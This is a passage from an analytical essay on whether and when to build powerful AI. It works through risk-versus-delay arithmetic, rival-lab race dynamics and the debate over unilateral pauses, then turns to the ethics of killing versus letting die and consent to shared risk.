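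This is a claim that *r* used to be close to zero and is now high. Amodei gives no number, but if two years of work would halve the risk, *r* is about 35 percent a year. With Bostrom's hazard of 2.5 percent, the simple rule would then be to launch once the risk falls to about 7 percent. That would take a little over a year from a starting risk of 10 percent, much as Amodei suggests, but almost six years from 50 percent. So people who share his optimism about safety research but doubt that the starting risk is low should want a longer delay than he does.

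In November, Amodei rejected comparing AI to a dice roll with fixed odds, arguing that the odds depend on how carefully developers work. He still considers a complete halt to development infeasible and undesirable. He proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version.

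Lifland (2026) estimated the effects for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Applying the 60-to-90-day period to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, though Lifland stresses that these estimates are very uncertain. The 14-day version would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Postponing one large training run by six weeks while other research continued would gain only two or three days.

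The table shows what such delays might achieve if the risk starts at 50 percent and safety research continues throughout. It uses the estimated delays to white-collar automation.

| Length of the delay | Risk left if research cuts it by 10% a year | Risk left if research cuts it by 35% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Four weeks (14-day waiting period) | 49.6% | 48.7% |
| Four months (60-to-90-day waiting period) | 48.4% | 44.5% |
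| Two years | 41% | 25% |
| Ten years | 18% | 1.5% |

Even the small reductions in risk from these waiting periods can be worthwhile. A four-month delay that cut the risk from 50 percent to 48.4 percent would be equivalent to saving about 130 million of the people alive today. On the earlier illustrative figures, delaying medicine by four months would lead to between 1 and 6 million deaths. If the starting risk were only 1 percent, the same delay would save the equivalent of about 3 million people, and it would be hard to say whether it was worthwhile.

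Lifland welcomes the waiting periods but thinks they are far too short. He doesn't think we are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to make superintelligence safe, and he thinks making the risk very small would take many years. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project's work, argues for roughly a decade of slower and more open development. Researchers would use that time to solve the safety problem, and governments would use it to spread the benefits and keep a few people from gaining unprecedented power. Lifland says the United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so such a delay would probably require an international agreement.

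## Does a less careful rival lower the bar for a careful developer?

In the comparisons so far, a developer that held back left the world without the system, at least for a while. But if a rival would build one anyway, holding back leaves the world with the rival's system. A developer that considers itself more careful can then argue that going ahead makes everyone safer, even if it would otherwise think the system too dangerous to build.

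Many people in the industry see themselves in this position. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a petition acknowledging that no lab can slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure". In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. The labs are racing despite concerns about safety. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

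### When the alternative is someone else's AI

Suppose a developer's system would carry a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and a rival's system a 20 percent risk. Assume that only the first system built matters, and leave the benefits aside for now. If the developer stops and the rival is 90 percent likely to build, the risk is 90 percent of 20 percent, or 18 percent, so building looks safer. If the rival is only 40 percent likely to build, stopping leaves a risk of 8 percent and is safer. The two choices are equally risky when the rival is 50 percent likely to build.

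The benefits change this picture. Let *T* be the threshold for building in a forced choice with no rival, *c* the chance that the rival builds if the developer stops, and *s* the probability that the rival's system is safe. If success would be equally good whoever achieved it, and failure equally bad, building has the better expected outcome when the developer's own probability of safety is

*p > (1 − c)T + cs*

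The new bar is an average of the old bar and the probability that the rival's system is safe, weighted by how likely the rival is to build. The table shows the new bar for a rival whose system is 80 percent likely to be safe.

| Bar with no rival | Rival 40% likely to build | Rival 90% likely to build | Rival certain to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 91% | 82% | 80% |
| 90% | 86% | 81% | 80% |
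| 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 62% | 77% | 80% |

A less careful rival greatly lowers the bar for a developer who would normally demand 99 percent confidence, but raises it for one who would have built at even odds. This is because the rival would probably deliver the benefits anyway and has less than a 50 percent chance of causing disaster. The objectors' two main complaints about holding back are that it would deprive the world of cures and that it would leave careless developers to build the AI instead. These complaints work against each other, because the more certain the rival is to build, the fewer cures the world loses when the careful developer stops.

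If the rival is certain to build, the old threshold no longer applies, and the developer only has to be safer than the rival. By that standard, a developer with a 60 percent risk of catastrophe should build if the rival's risk is 70 percent. Following this rule leads to the better of two terrible outcomes, which is a good reason to ask whether others are possible.

However, the rival's success might be worse than the developer's. Amodei rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A dictatorship with a perfectly safe system might use it to stay in power forever. In the earlier example without benefits, the rival is 90 percent likely to build and, if it does, 80 percent likely to succeed. If permanent dictatorship would be a tenth as bad as extinction, the developer could accept a risk of up to 25 percent instead of 18 percent. If it would be half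 as bad, the limit is 54 percent, and if it would be equally bad, 90 percent. People who agree about every technical risk could therefore disagree about whether to build because they disagree about how bad the rival's rule would be.

### What the developer adds to the race

In the example, the developer was certain to finish first and its racing did no harm. Either assumption could be wrong, so the next table uses a 60 percent chance of finishing first and adds 5 percentage points of risk from haste on each side.

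| If the developer races | Risk of catastrophe | Stopping is safer if the rival's chance of building is below |
|---|---|---|
| It certainly finishes first | 10% | 50% |
| It finishes first 60% of the time | 14% | 70% |
| It certainly finishes first, but haste adds 5 points | 15% | 75% |
| It finishes first 60% of the time, and haste adds 5 points | 19% | 95% |

On the assumptions in the last row, stopping is slightly safer even when the rival is 90 percent likely to go ahead.

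Amodei concedes that a leading company speeds up everyone else. He thinks Anthropic makes up for this with what he calls a "Race to the Top", showing that responsible practices are possible and giving competitors reasons to copy them. For example, he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. He says that once a few have done so, the other companies nearly always become more interested in that practice. If such pressure cut the rival's risk from 20 percent to 12, and haste added no risk, the second row's 14 percent would become about 11.

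His evidence is his own experience of recruiting, and he gives no measure of how much safer other companies have become. But one of his critics accepts part of the claim. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) argues that the company's strategy as a whole is deeply flawed, but grants that it has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Anthropic may have made its rivals both more careful and faster, and nobody has worked out which effect is larger.

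The case for building because of a rival therefore depends on how careful the developer is, how likely the rival is to carry on alone, and how the developer's own work affects the rival. Developers are badly placed to judge how careful they are. If two companies each put their own risk at 10 percent and the other's at 20, at least one of them is wrong. Suppose both systems really carry a risk of 15 percent. If one company stopped and the other were 90 percent likely to build, the risk would be 13.5 percent, compared with 15 percent if the first company had built. Yet each company would conclude that it should build, because it would estimate the risk at 10 percent if it built and 18 percent if it stopped.

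### How far behind are the rivals?

A developer's lead limits how much it can achieve by stopping. If the runner-up is a month behind and keeps going, a leader that stops for good delays powerful AI by about a month. That adds little safety, but it also leads to relatively few deaths, between 250,000 and 1.6 million on the earlier illustrative figures for delayed medicine.

The research group Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The gap between American companies is much smaller. CA23 predicts that Anthropic will have less than a month's lead when it most needs one, though this is a critic's guess. Estimates like Epoch's are also based on released models, and a company may have a better one it hasn't released.

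Anthropic now takes rivals into account in its rules. In early versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it committed to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. In the February 2026 version, it argues that if careful developers stopped while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still says it would delay a dangerous model while it had a significant lead, but it no longer promises to wait once competitors have caught up.

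How much that delay would reduce the risk depends on the speed of safety research. If research cut the risk by 35 percent a year, the optimistic pace that Amodei's remarks about an extra year or two might imply, a seven-month wait would lower a 10 percent risk to 7.8 percent, and a one-month wait would lower it to 9.6 percent. Both waits would reduce the risk further if research sped up once the developer had the dangerous system to study, as Bostrom expects.

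### The argument over stopping alone

In the fall of 2026, people who agreed that AI might kill everyone argued over whether to ask companies to stop if their rivals would not. In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander named this demand SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his definition in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Under SURA, companies that take the danger seriously must stop regardless of what their competitors do. Their employees should quit, even if they work on safety and think their company is better than the others. A country that takes the danger seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if it expects other countries to keep racing.

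Alexander prefers what he calls Plan A, a pause that every government agrees to. He doubts that it will happen, so he also wants to protect Plan C, which is for cases without such an agreement. As Buterin (2026) describes Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA*, the safety-minded companies first widen their lead, then agree on a pause among themselves when they are on the verge of dangerous superintelligence. They then put all their effort into making one AI safe, and release it at the last moment before the less careful companies catch up. By Mowshowitz's account, Alexander thinks that SURA would wreck this plan for a slightly better chance at Plan A.

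Some made-up numbers illustrate the disagreement. Suppose a global pause has a 10 percent chance of happening, and humanity's chance of survival is 95 percent with a pause and 80 percent without one. The overall chance of survival is then 81.5 percent. Now suppose a SURA campaign doubles the chance of a pause to 20 percent, but lowers the chance of survival without one because the most careful people have left the race. The campaign is worthwhile only if it lowers that chance by less than 2 points. If the chance of survival without a pause were 40 percent to begin with, the campaign could lower it by almost 7 points and still be worthwhile. So people who think a race is nearly hopeless have much more reason to support SURA, and Alexander says so.

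The economics blogger Nicholas Decker took Alexander's side in *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026). He argues that safety measures are expensive and that only companies with a lead and some market power can afford them. If the leaders paused now, he says, the others would catch up and everyone would take more risks. He also thinks there is no realistic way for AI to kill us all within three years. (Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, but Decker says his views are independent of the sponsorship.) If he is right about the three years, a leader could pause for a few months with little danger that a careless rival would cause a catastrophe in the meantime. But the leader would risk losing its lead, which Decker thinks it will need later.

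Mowshowitz, by contrast, thinks that someone helping to build a thing that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop, and he doesn't think the existence of competitors is automatically good enough. He grants that Alexander's strongest point is the need to prepare for failing to get a global pause, since nobody knows whether one will happen. But he thinks that many of the actions Alexander treats as trade-offs would help both plans, and that moderate forms of SURA probably would too, though he is unsure. For example, employees who quit and explain why may frighten politicians into an agreement and also make the remaining companies more careful. Some of Alexander's opponents add that taking part is wrong whatever the odds.

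Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected that anybody can use the argument for Plan C. Its supporters say that powerful AI is dangerous and they are the good guys, so they should build it first. Buterin sees hardly any practical difference between this and the open nationalism of people who want America to dominate AI. Against Alexander, he cited one of Alexander's own essays, which praised "asymmetric" weapons, such as logical debate, that work better for people who are right. Violence is symmetric, because a bad person's punches hit just as hard, and Buterin thinks racing is symmetric too.

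The charge is partly fair, because an argument that persuades every competitor to race can't show which of them should win. But some competitors may still be more careful than others, even if all of them claim to be careful. Buterin's objection is best taken as a demand for evidence that outsiders can check. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he also warned that Plan C could create mistrust among the safety-focused labs. That would be a serious problem because the plan relies on those labs to agree on a pause at the most dangerous moment.

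Alexander answered with analogies, which Pace (2026) quotes in full in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. He thinks war is evil, but would not ask Ukraine to surrender or good people to desert its army. He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons, but doesn't think any should do so while its enemies keep theirs. Pace replied with analogies of his own. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government of Mexico, and a second group arms itself to overthrow the government first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it manages to stop the cartels, should reward the second group or arrest it too.

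Alexander's analogy is about what a participant should do when it can't stop the other side, while Pace's is about how an authority that can stop both sides should treat them. A government could accept that each company has a reason to keep racing and still restrain all of them. Alexander's example of nuclear weapons also differs from AI because a country can keep its weapons for decades as a deterrent without using them, but under Plan C the careful developer has to release its AI before the rival catches up.

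### A pause with a way out

Much of this dispute concerns a company that stops and never starts again. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, says that Alexander's conclusions don't hold for a better proposal. Under that proposal, a leading company would announce that it had stopped its largest training runs, and perhaps its smaller experiments on capabilities too. Its staff would move to safety research and products instead of losing their jobs. If nobody else paused in response, the company would resume training.

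Suppose again that a developer has a 60 percent chance of finishing first, and that the risk is 10 percent if it does and 20 percent if its rival does. Racing then carries a 14 percent risk overall. If the developer pauses and the rival doesn't, the developer resumes with only a 40 percent chance of finishing first, and the risk rises to 16 percent. Suppose the risk falls to 4 percent if the rival pauses too. The developer should then try the pause if it sees more than a one-in-six chance that the rival will join. On the same figures, a permanent stop requires at least a 30 percent chance that the rival will give up for good, which is much harder to believe.

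Irving doesn't think it would be easy to get companies to do this. A company that makes a pause conditional has to decide later whether the conditions have been met, using ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, and companies rarely act on such evidence. A plain decision to stop may be simpler to carry out. One advantage a single company has over a group is that it can define the pause to fit its own teams and projects, then work out a stricter common definition with others later.

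An agreement among governments would change the calculation more. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an earlier dialogue by Alexander, an opponent of a pause keeps objecting that China would race ahead, even though the supporter explains that China would be pausing too. A stronger objection would be that China might refuse to sign, or might sign and then cheat. If a rival that had signed was 20 percent likely to cheat successfully, the risk from its system would be 4 percent in the running example, well below the developer's own 10 percent, and inspections could reduce it further.

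Whether the rival continues therefore depends partly on policy. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, lists the ability to restrain AI development as one of three things that safe development depends on, along with progress in safety research and the ability to judge risk. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was giving his own views.) A government that treats the race as fixed may make no effort to build that ability, and then the race will continue.

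### Why a worse disaster might not slow a race

One might hope that if the danger were terrible enough, the competitors would all back off on their own. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, has a model in which they don't. Two players race to deploy AI with superhuman abilities. Whoever deploys first pays a cost *I* and wins a prize *V* if the system is safe. If it isn't safe, both players suffer the same loss *D*. With a probability of safety *π* and no prize for coming second, the expected payoffs are

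*first: πV − (1 − π)D − I*

*second: −(1 − π)D*

The loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Going first is better whenever *πV* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

For example, suppose the system is 80 percent likely to be safe, the prize is 10 and the cost is 1. If each player would lose 100 in a catastrophe, the first player's expected loss is 13 and the second's is 20, so both rush to be first even though both expect to lose. If each would lose 1,000, the expected losses are 193 and 200, and the advantage of going first is still 7. Tan calls the range of prizes for which players race toward an expected loss the "suicide region". In this example, it runs from 1.25 to about 26 when each player would lose 100 in a catastrophe, and from 1.25 to about 251 when each would lose 1,000. Someone deciding for both players would not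 deploy for a prize below about 51 if each would lose 100.

The result depends on the strong assumption that the other player is certain to deploy, which is why the second player's payoff includes the full risk. Tan is open about this, since his model begins with the race already under way. If the rival were only 90 percent likely to deploy, the better choice would depend on the size of the catastrophe. When a catastrophe means a loss of 100, a player who waits has an expected loss of 18 instead of 20, so it is still better to go first and lose 13. When it means a loss of 1,000, waiting has an expected loss of 180 instead of 200, which is better than the 193 expected from going first. In this example, a 10 percent chance that the rival will hold back is enough to stop the race if a catastrophe means a loss of more than 350.

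Tan also cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which players choose whether to race at all. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. Which model fits better depends on whether competitors in the real race still respond to each other, and talk in 2026 of agreements among companies suggests that they may.

The race gets worse when developers believe they are more careful than their rivals. If a player thinks its system is safer than the rival's, going first also reduces the expected loss from catastrophe by *D*, the size of that loss if it happens, times the difference in safety. Tan calls this reduction the "saviour premium". With a difference of 10 percentage points, the premium is 10 when *D* is 100, and 100 when *D* is 1,000. So among developers who trust themselves more than their rivals, those who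 fear catastrophe most have the most reason to hurry. Tan gives Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman as examples. Amodei rejects the description, saying the Race to the Top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

Tan proposes making victory less valuable by promising part of the prize to whoever comes second. In the example with a catastrophe costing 100, the second player would have to receive about 49 percent of the prize for the race to stop being reckless. He also suggests that developers put down a deposit, which they would lose if they deployed a system without an independent safety certificate. The ideal deposit would be twice what a global catastrophe would cost one player. Nobody could pay that much, but he thinks a smaller deposit would still help. Reliable monitoring would let a leader slow down while its rivals were far behind. Near the end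 of the race, it could instead speed players up, because one that saw its rival about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system first.

### When the most optimistic developer decides

Developers can also build too early through honest mistakes, even when there is no prize for coming first. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Thomas Douglas and the researcher Anders Sandberg described this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When any member of a group can act alone, and each acts on its own judgment, the member most optimistic about the action determines whether it happens.

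Suppose that a system is too dangerous to build, and that each developer able to build it has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe enough. With one developer, the chance that somebody builds it is 10 percent. With five who judge independently, it is 41 percent, and with ten it is 65 percent. The risk rises this way even if none of them is reckless or greedy. If five developers instead voted and followed the majority, they would get it wrong less than 1 percent of the time. In reality, developers read the same research and run similar tests, so their mistakes will often coincide. That lowers the chance that at least one of them builds the system, but it also makes the vote less reliable.

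Bostrom and his colleagues recommend that people in this position give weight to the others' judgment and hold back more than they would if they were alone. A developer that is the only one willing to go ahead should ask why everyone else has decided against it. Tan presents his saviour premium as a version of the curse, but the two problems need different remedies, because pooling evidence might help with an honest mistake and sharing the prize would not.

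The unilateralist's curse gives a reason to set a higher bar for building than for holding back, regardless of how bad each mistake would be. If one developer wrongly holds back, another can still build the system, but if one wrongly builds it, the others can't undo the result. This reason doesn't apply when a decision binds everyone. If any one of ten governments could veto building a system, the most pessimistic one would decide, and a safe system might never get built.

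Stopping also looks pointless when there are many developers. If five rivals are each 40 percent likely to go ahead, and they decide independently, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one will. Each developer can truthfully say that somebody else would probably build the system, but the chance that it will go ahead itself helps make this true for the others.

### The German bomb

The Manhattan Project is the best-known case of scientists building a terrible weapon because they feared that a worse rival would build it first. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in an August 1939 letter, written with help from the physicist Leo Szilard, that a bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized.

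In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and burn the whole planet. Hans Bethe soon found mistakes in the calculation. Teller and two colleagues, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, concluded in a report dated 1946 that the burning air would lose energy faster than it produced it, so the fire would die out. They still wrote that further work was highly desirable, because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental foundation.

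Rudner wondered in 1953 what probability the scientists had required. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an answer, based on an interview with Arthur Compton, a leader of the project. By her account, Compton had decided to stop if the chance of destroying the earth was more than about three in a million, and the calculations put it slightly lower. Bethe later rejected the story, saying that the physicists had concluded the reaction was impossible and had never calculated a probability of three in a million. It is hard to see how they could have, since they were comparing energy gained with energy lost. The figure may have been Compton's rough way of expressing great confidence, or Buck may have misunderstood him.

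In his 1956 memoir, Compton recalled thinking that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. If that was his view in 1942, the prospect of a German bomb did not raise the risk of extinction he would accept. A German bomb would have been no more likely than an American one to ignite the air, since the physics would have been the same. The reason to build the bomb first concerned who would own it, as in Amodei's argument about authoritarian states.

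The scientists also overestimated their rival. By 1942 the German army had given up on building a bomb in time for the war, but the Allies had no firm evidence of this until November 1944, when an intelligence team captured German scientists' papers in Strasbourg. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Americans tested their first bomb in July. By then the government wanted the bomb for the war with Japan. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had joined the project only because he feared a German bomb. He left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 after learning that there wasn't going to be one, but nearly all his colleagues stayed to finish the work.

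## Is causing a catastrophe worse than failing to prevent one?

All the calculations so far count a death that AI causes the same as a death that AI could have prevented. Bostrom relies on this when he answers "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" by saying that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. But in Bostrom's version people die of old age and disease, rather than being killed by a machine that somebody built. Many people think it is worse to kill than to let die. If they are right, building AI that kills people could be a more serious mistake than failing to build AI that would have saved the same number.

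### Killing and letting die

Philosophers distinguish doing harm from allowing it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* surveys the long debate about this distinction. A developer does harm if its system wipes out humanity, and allows harm if it holds back a system that would have cured diseases people are dying of.

James Rachels argued in 1975 that killing is no worse than letting die when everything else is equal. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to drown his own cousin the same way, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels thought Jones was as bad as Smith.

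Warren Quinn replied that the distinction between killing and letting die concerns how much it takes to *justify* each. It takes less to justify the police entering your home than a neighbor doing so, but an unjustified police break-in is at least as bad. Similarly, killing may need a much stronger justification than letting die, even if both are equally wicked when unjustified. For AI, the question that matters is how much justification each choice needs, since both sides think they have one.

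In an example from Frances Kamm, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander could turn it onto another track, where it would kill five others. Kamm thinks it is clear that the bystander must leave the trolley alone. If killing needed no more justification than letting die, the bystander could decide by tossing a coin. If building powerful AI and holding back also had equal stakes, her reasoning would favor holding back.

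Quinn also explained why killing should be harder to justify. If other people were allowed to injure or kill you whenever they stood to gain more than you lost, your body would belong to "the human community" rather than to you, to be used for the greatest overall benefit.

A developer may count as killing people even if it expected its system to be safe and the system did the killing. A poisoner still kills if the dose had a 20 percent chance of failing, and Quinn thought that a passenger who lets a train run someone over in order to get where he is going kills that person, because the train is acting for him. Fiona Woollard thinks it is less clear how the distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it applies to people who design machines, because it depends partly on conventions that nobody has yet established.

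### Giving extra weight to the harm one does

We can add this idea to the threshold for building by counting the harm a developer causes *w* times as heavily as the harm it fails to prevent. Building is then the better choice when

*p > wL / (wL + B)*

If the stakes are equal and *w* is 10, the system must be at least 91 percent likely to be safe, instead of 50 percent.

| Weight on harm the developer causes | Threshold if *B* equals *L* | Threshold if *B* is ten times *L* |
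|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 67% | 17% |
| 5 | 83% | 33% |
| 10 | 91% | 50% |
| 99 | 99% | 91% |

If the stakes are equal, the panel that was 80 percent confident in a system should approve it only if *w* is less than 4. Someone who thinks the stakes are equal but demands 99 percent confidence in effect counts a death caused by AI as 99 times as serious as one AI could have prevented.

A tenfold margin for miscalculation gives the same numbers, but for a different reason. Better estimates would let a developer reduce that margin, but they wouldn't change *w*.

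The right value of *w* is hard to determine. Most people think the bystander may turn the trolley if there is only one person on the other track, which suggests that *w* is less than 5. But Kamm describes a driver who can get five people to hospital in time for a snakebite antidote only by running over someone in the road. Running that person over seems wrong, which suggests that *w* is more than 5. Philosophers have argued about such pairs of cases for decades without agreeing on an explanation, so a single number for *w* is at best a rough summary.

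The duty not to kill can't have infinite weight, because it would then forbid any action that carries a risk of killing. Häggström (2025) points out in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that even crossing the street has a tiny chance of setting off a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start a world war.

Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill think that giving even a finite extra weight to doing harm is a problem, because everything we do may have harmful effects in the distant future that we can't foresee. If we must give those harms extra weight, we should apparently do as little as possible. According to Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh (2025), in *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Mogensen and MacAskill deny that doing good has the same special importance as doing harm, so equally likely good effects wouldn't cancel out the harms.

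Charlotte Unruh's reply depends on whether an action raises anyone's risk of harm, as far as we can tell beforehand. Driving to the shops doesn't noticeably raise the risk for anyone in the year 2500, but launching a system with a 10 percent chance of killing everyone raises it for people alive now. Giving extra weight to causing harm could therefore apply to AI without paralyzing us in ordinary life.

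### Nobody has asked the passengers

Häggström compares AI companies to a taxi driver approaching a canal bridge that has begun to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1 percent chance of killing all four people in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström thinks the head of an AI company has even more reason for restraint, because he is risking eight billion lives and has asked hardly any of those people for permission.

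The objectors can fairly complain that nobody in the example needs to arrive five minutes sooner. Häggström assumes that failure would be many orders of magnitude worse than success would be good, which they deny. Suppose instead that one passenger is having a heart attack, and arriving five minutes sooner would raise his chance of survival by 10 percentage points. The jump would then save about 0.1 lives on average and lose about 0.04. If everyone in the car agrees, the driver should probably jump. If he asks nobody, and the harm he does to his three passengers counts tenfold, the expected loss rises to the equivalent of about 0.31 lives and he should wait.

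Bostrom's heart patient is like the sick passenger, except that he risks only his own life. Bostrom has replied to critics of the comparison that one can work out the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. That is true, but a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient even when the operation is a good bet. The comparison shows that a large risk can be worth taking, but not whether one person may take it for another.

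Medicine's rule of informed consent is hard to apply to something that affects everyone. As Häggström says, if each person had a veto, nobody could carry out a project that put many people at risk, and most of the technological progress that made us rich would have been impossible. But the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects that anything less than a veto is not informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

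Häggström's solution is collective consent. He wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand, and says we have nothing like that now.

A vote would make the risk easier to justify, but some people would still face it against their will. Suppose we count harm ten times as heavily only when it falls on people who have not agreed to the risk. At equal stakes, the threshold for building is then 91 percent if nobody agrees, 85 percent if half the population does, 66 percent if nine out of ten do, and 50 percent only if everybody does.

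People also disagree about how much risk they would accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept in exchange for AI's benefits, and puts his own at 2 percent. He thinks the risk is worth taking because AI might save us from other disasters. Häggström warns against letting companies take such a risk with each new model. After 35 releases that each had a 2 percent chance of ending the world, we would more likely than not be extinct.

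People who are dying haven't agreed to a delay in building powerful AI, just as others haven't agreed to the risk of building it. The two cases still differ, because a surgeon needs a patient's permission to operate but not to decline to operate. It would be different if someone else stopped a willing surgeon from treating a willing patient, as a ban on powerful AI might do.

### The old gain and the young pay

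Even if building AI raised average life expectancy, it could shorten some people's lives to lengthen others'. The table assumes that a successful system would give everyone 20 more years and a failed one would kill everyone at once.

| Years left without AI | Highest risk at which the person's life expectancy still rises | Change in life expectancy if the risk is 33% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 12 years gained |
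| 20 | 50% | 7 years gained |
| 40 | 33% | No change |
| 60 | 25% | 7 years lost |

A risk of 33 percent is the most that someone with the average 40 years left could accept without expecting to lose years of life. A launch at that risk would in effect take about seven years from each young adult and give about twelve to each person near death. If success instead brought 1,400 years of life, even a person with 60 years left would gain at any risk below 96 percent, and the old and young would disagree mainly about when to launch.

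Bostrom asks whether the worst off should get extra weight, and who they are. He rejects the idea that the young have a stronger claim merely because they have lived less. In his example, a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they receive a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. He thinks the 10-year-old's claim is no stronger. He also considers whether the poor would prefer to wait. People in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, because their much lower life expectancy outweighs their younger age.

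He thinks concern for relatives probably doesn't change the result much, because a grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they may want an earlier one for hers.

These are good reasons to help the old and the sick first, but weaker reasons to endanger other people in order to help them. For example, a doctor with one dose of a drug may give it to the sicker of two patients, but may not take an organ from a healthy person to save a sick one.

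In a related argument from 1991, the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette held that when nobody can reliably estimate a technology's dangers, regulators should protect the public before producers, and so should prefer rejecting a harmless technology to approving a harmful one. Her argument is most convincing when wrongly rejecting a technology mainly costs its makers money. If powerful AI would cure cancer, wrongly rejecting it would also harm patients, who are members of the public. In that case, her argument supports caution only to the extent that the benefits would go to the companies and their investors, or that patients could get them some other way.

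### Is it only a preference for things as they are?

The objectors may suspect that people who put extra weight on harm from building AI simply dislike change. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, give some evidence of how strong this bias can be. In one experiment, researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar and then offered to swap it for the other. About 90 percent kept what they had. In another, 60 percent of Californians with reliable electricity wanted to keep their service, and only 6 percent would take a cheaper, less reliable one. Among people who already had the less reliable service, 58 percent wanted to keep it and only 6 percent preferred the reliable one.

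Bostrom and Ord propose a test for this bias. Someone who thinks it would be bad to change something in one direction should also consider changing it in the other. If that seems bad too, they need to explain why the present level is about the best. Bostrom and Ord apply the test to human intelligence. People who oppose safely raising it rarely want to lower it, so Bostrom and Ord ask why our current intelligence should be just right.

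For AI, we could apply the test to how much danger we accept in exchange for better medicine. Someone who won't accept more danger to get AI's cures should consider the opposite trade, such as giving up much of modern biotechnology to reduce the risk of an engineered pandemic. If they reject that too, they have to explain why the present balance is right. They might answer that biotechnology already saves many lives, while AI's cures are mostly hypothetical, and that Ord puts the risk from AI three times as high as the risk from engineered pandemics. That answer is reasonable, but it relies on evidence about both benefits and risks, as the objectors want.

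It is also unclear which side status quo bias helps. As Bostrom and Ord note, the status quo can mean either how things are now or what will happen if nobody intervenes. Nobody has powerful AI yet, but companies will probably build it unless someone stops them. The bias could therefore make people too reluctant to build it or to interfere with companies that are.

The reversal test also cannot show that killing is no worse than letting die. Bostrom and Ord consider only whether the consequences of a change would be good, and leave open whether there are other moral limits on what we may do. They add that the test is less decisive for very large changes, and building powerful AI would surely be one.

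A more direct challenge comes from an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When they described one treatment program as saving 200 people for certain, 72 percent chose it over a gamble that might save all 600. When they described the same program as letting 400 die, only 22 percent chose it. Perhaps killing seems worse than letting die only because we think of killing as a loss and letting die as a missed gain. Kamm replies that in her driver case, the person in the road and the five passengers would all be losing their lives, and it still seems wrong to run that person over to save the passengers.

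### Is blocking a cure doing harm?

A government that bans powerful AI blocks others from helping, rather than just withholding its own help. If it stops a company from building a system that would have cured cancer, patients die partly because of the ban.

Philosophers have studied similar cases, in which someone removes a protection from a person in danger. In one by Jeff McMahan, a man jumps from a burning building and a firefighter puts a net under him, but the man's enemy pulls it away. The enemy clearly kills him. In another, your accountant has misunderstood you and is about to give a tenth of your income to save people in a starving village. If you phone to stop him, you seem only to let the villagers die. McMahan thinks it matters whether you provided the help, whether it needs anything more from you, and whether it is already working.

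A company that abandons its own unfinished system is like the person who phones the accountant, because the help it withdraws is its own. A government that forbids the system is more like the man's enemy, because it blocks help that someone else would provide. But unlike the net, the AI system is unfinished and might kill everyone.

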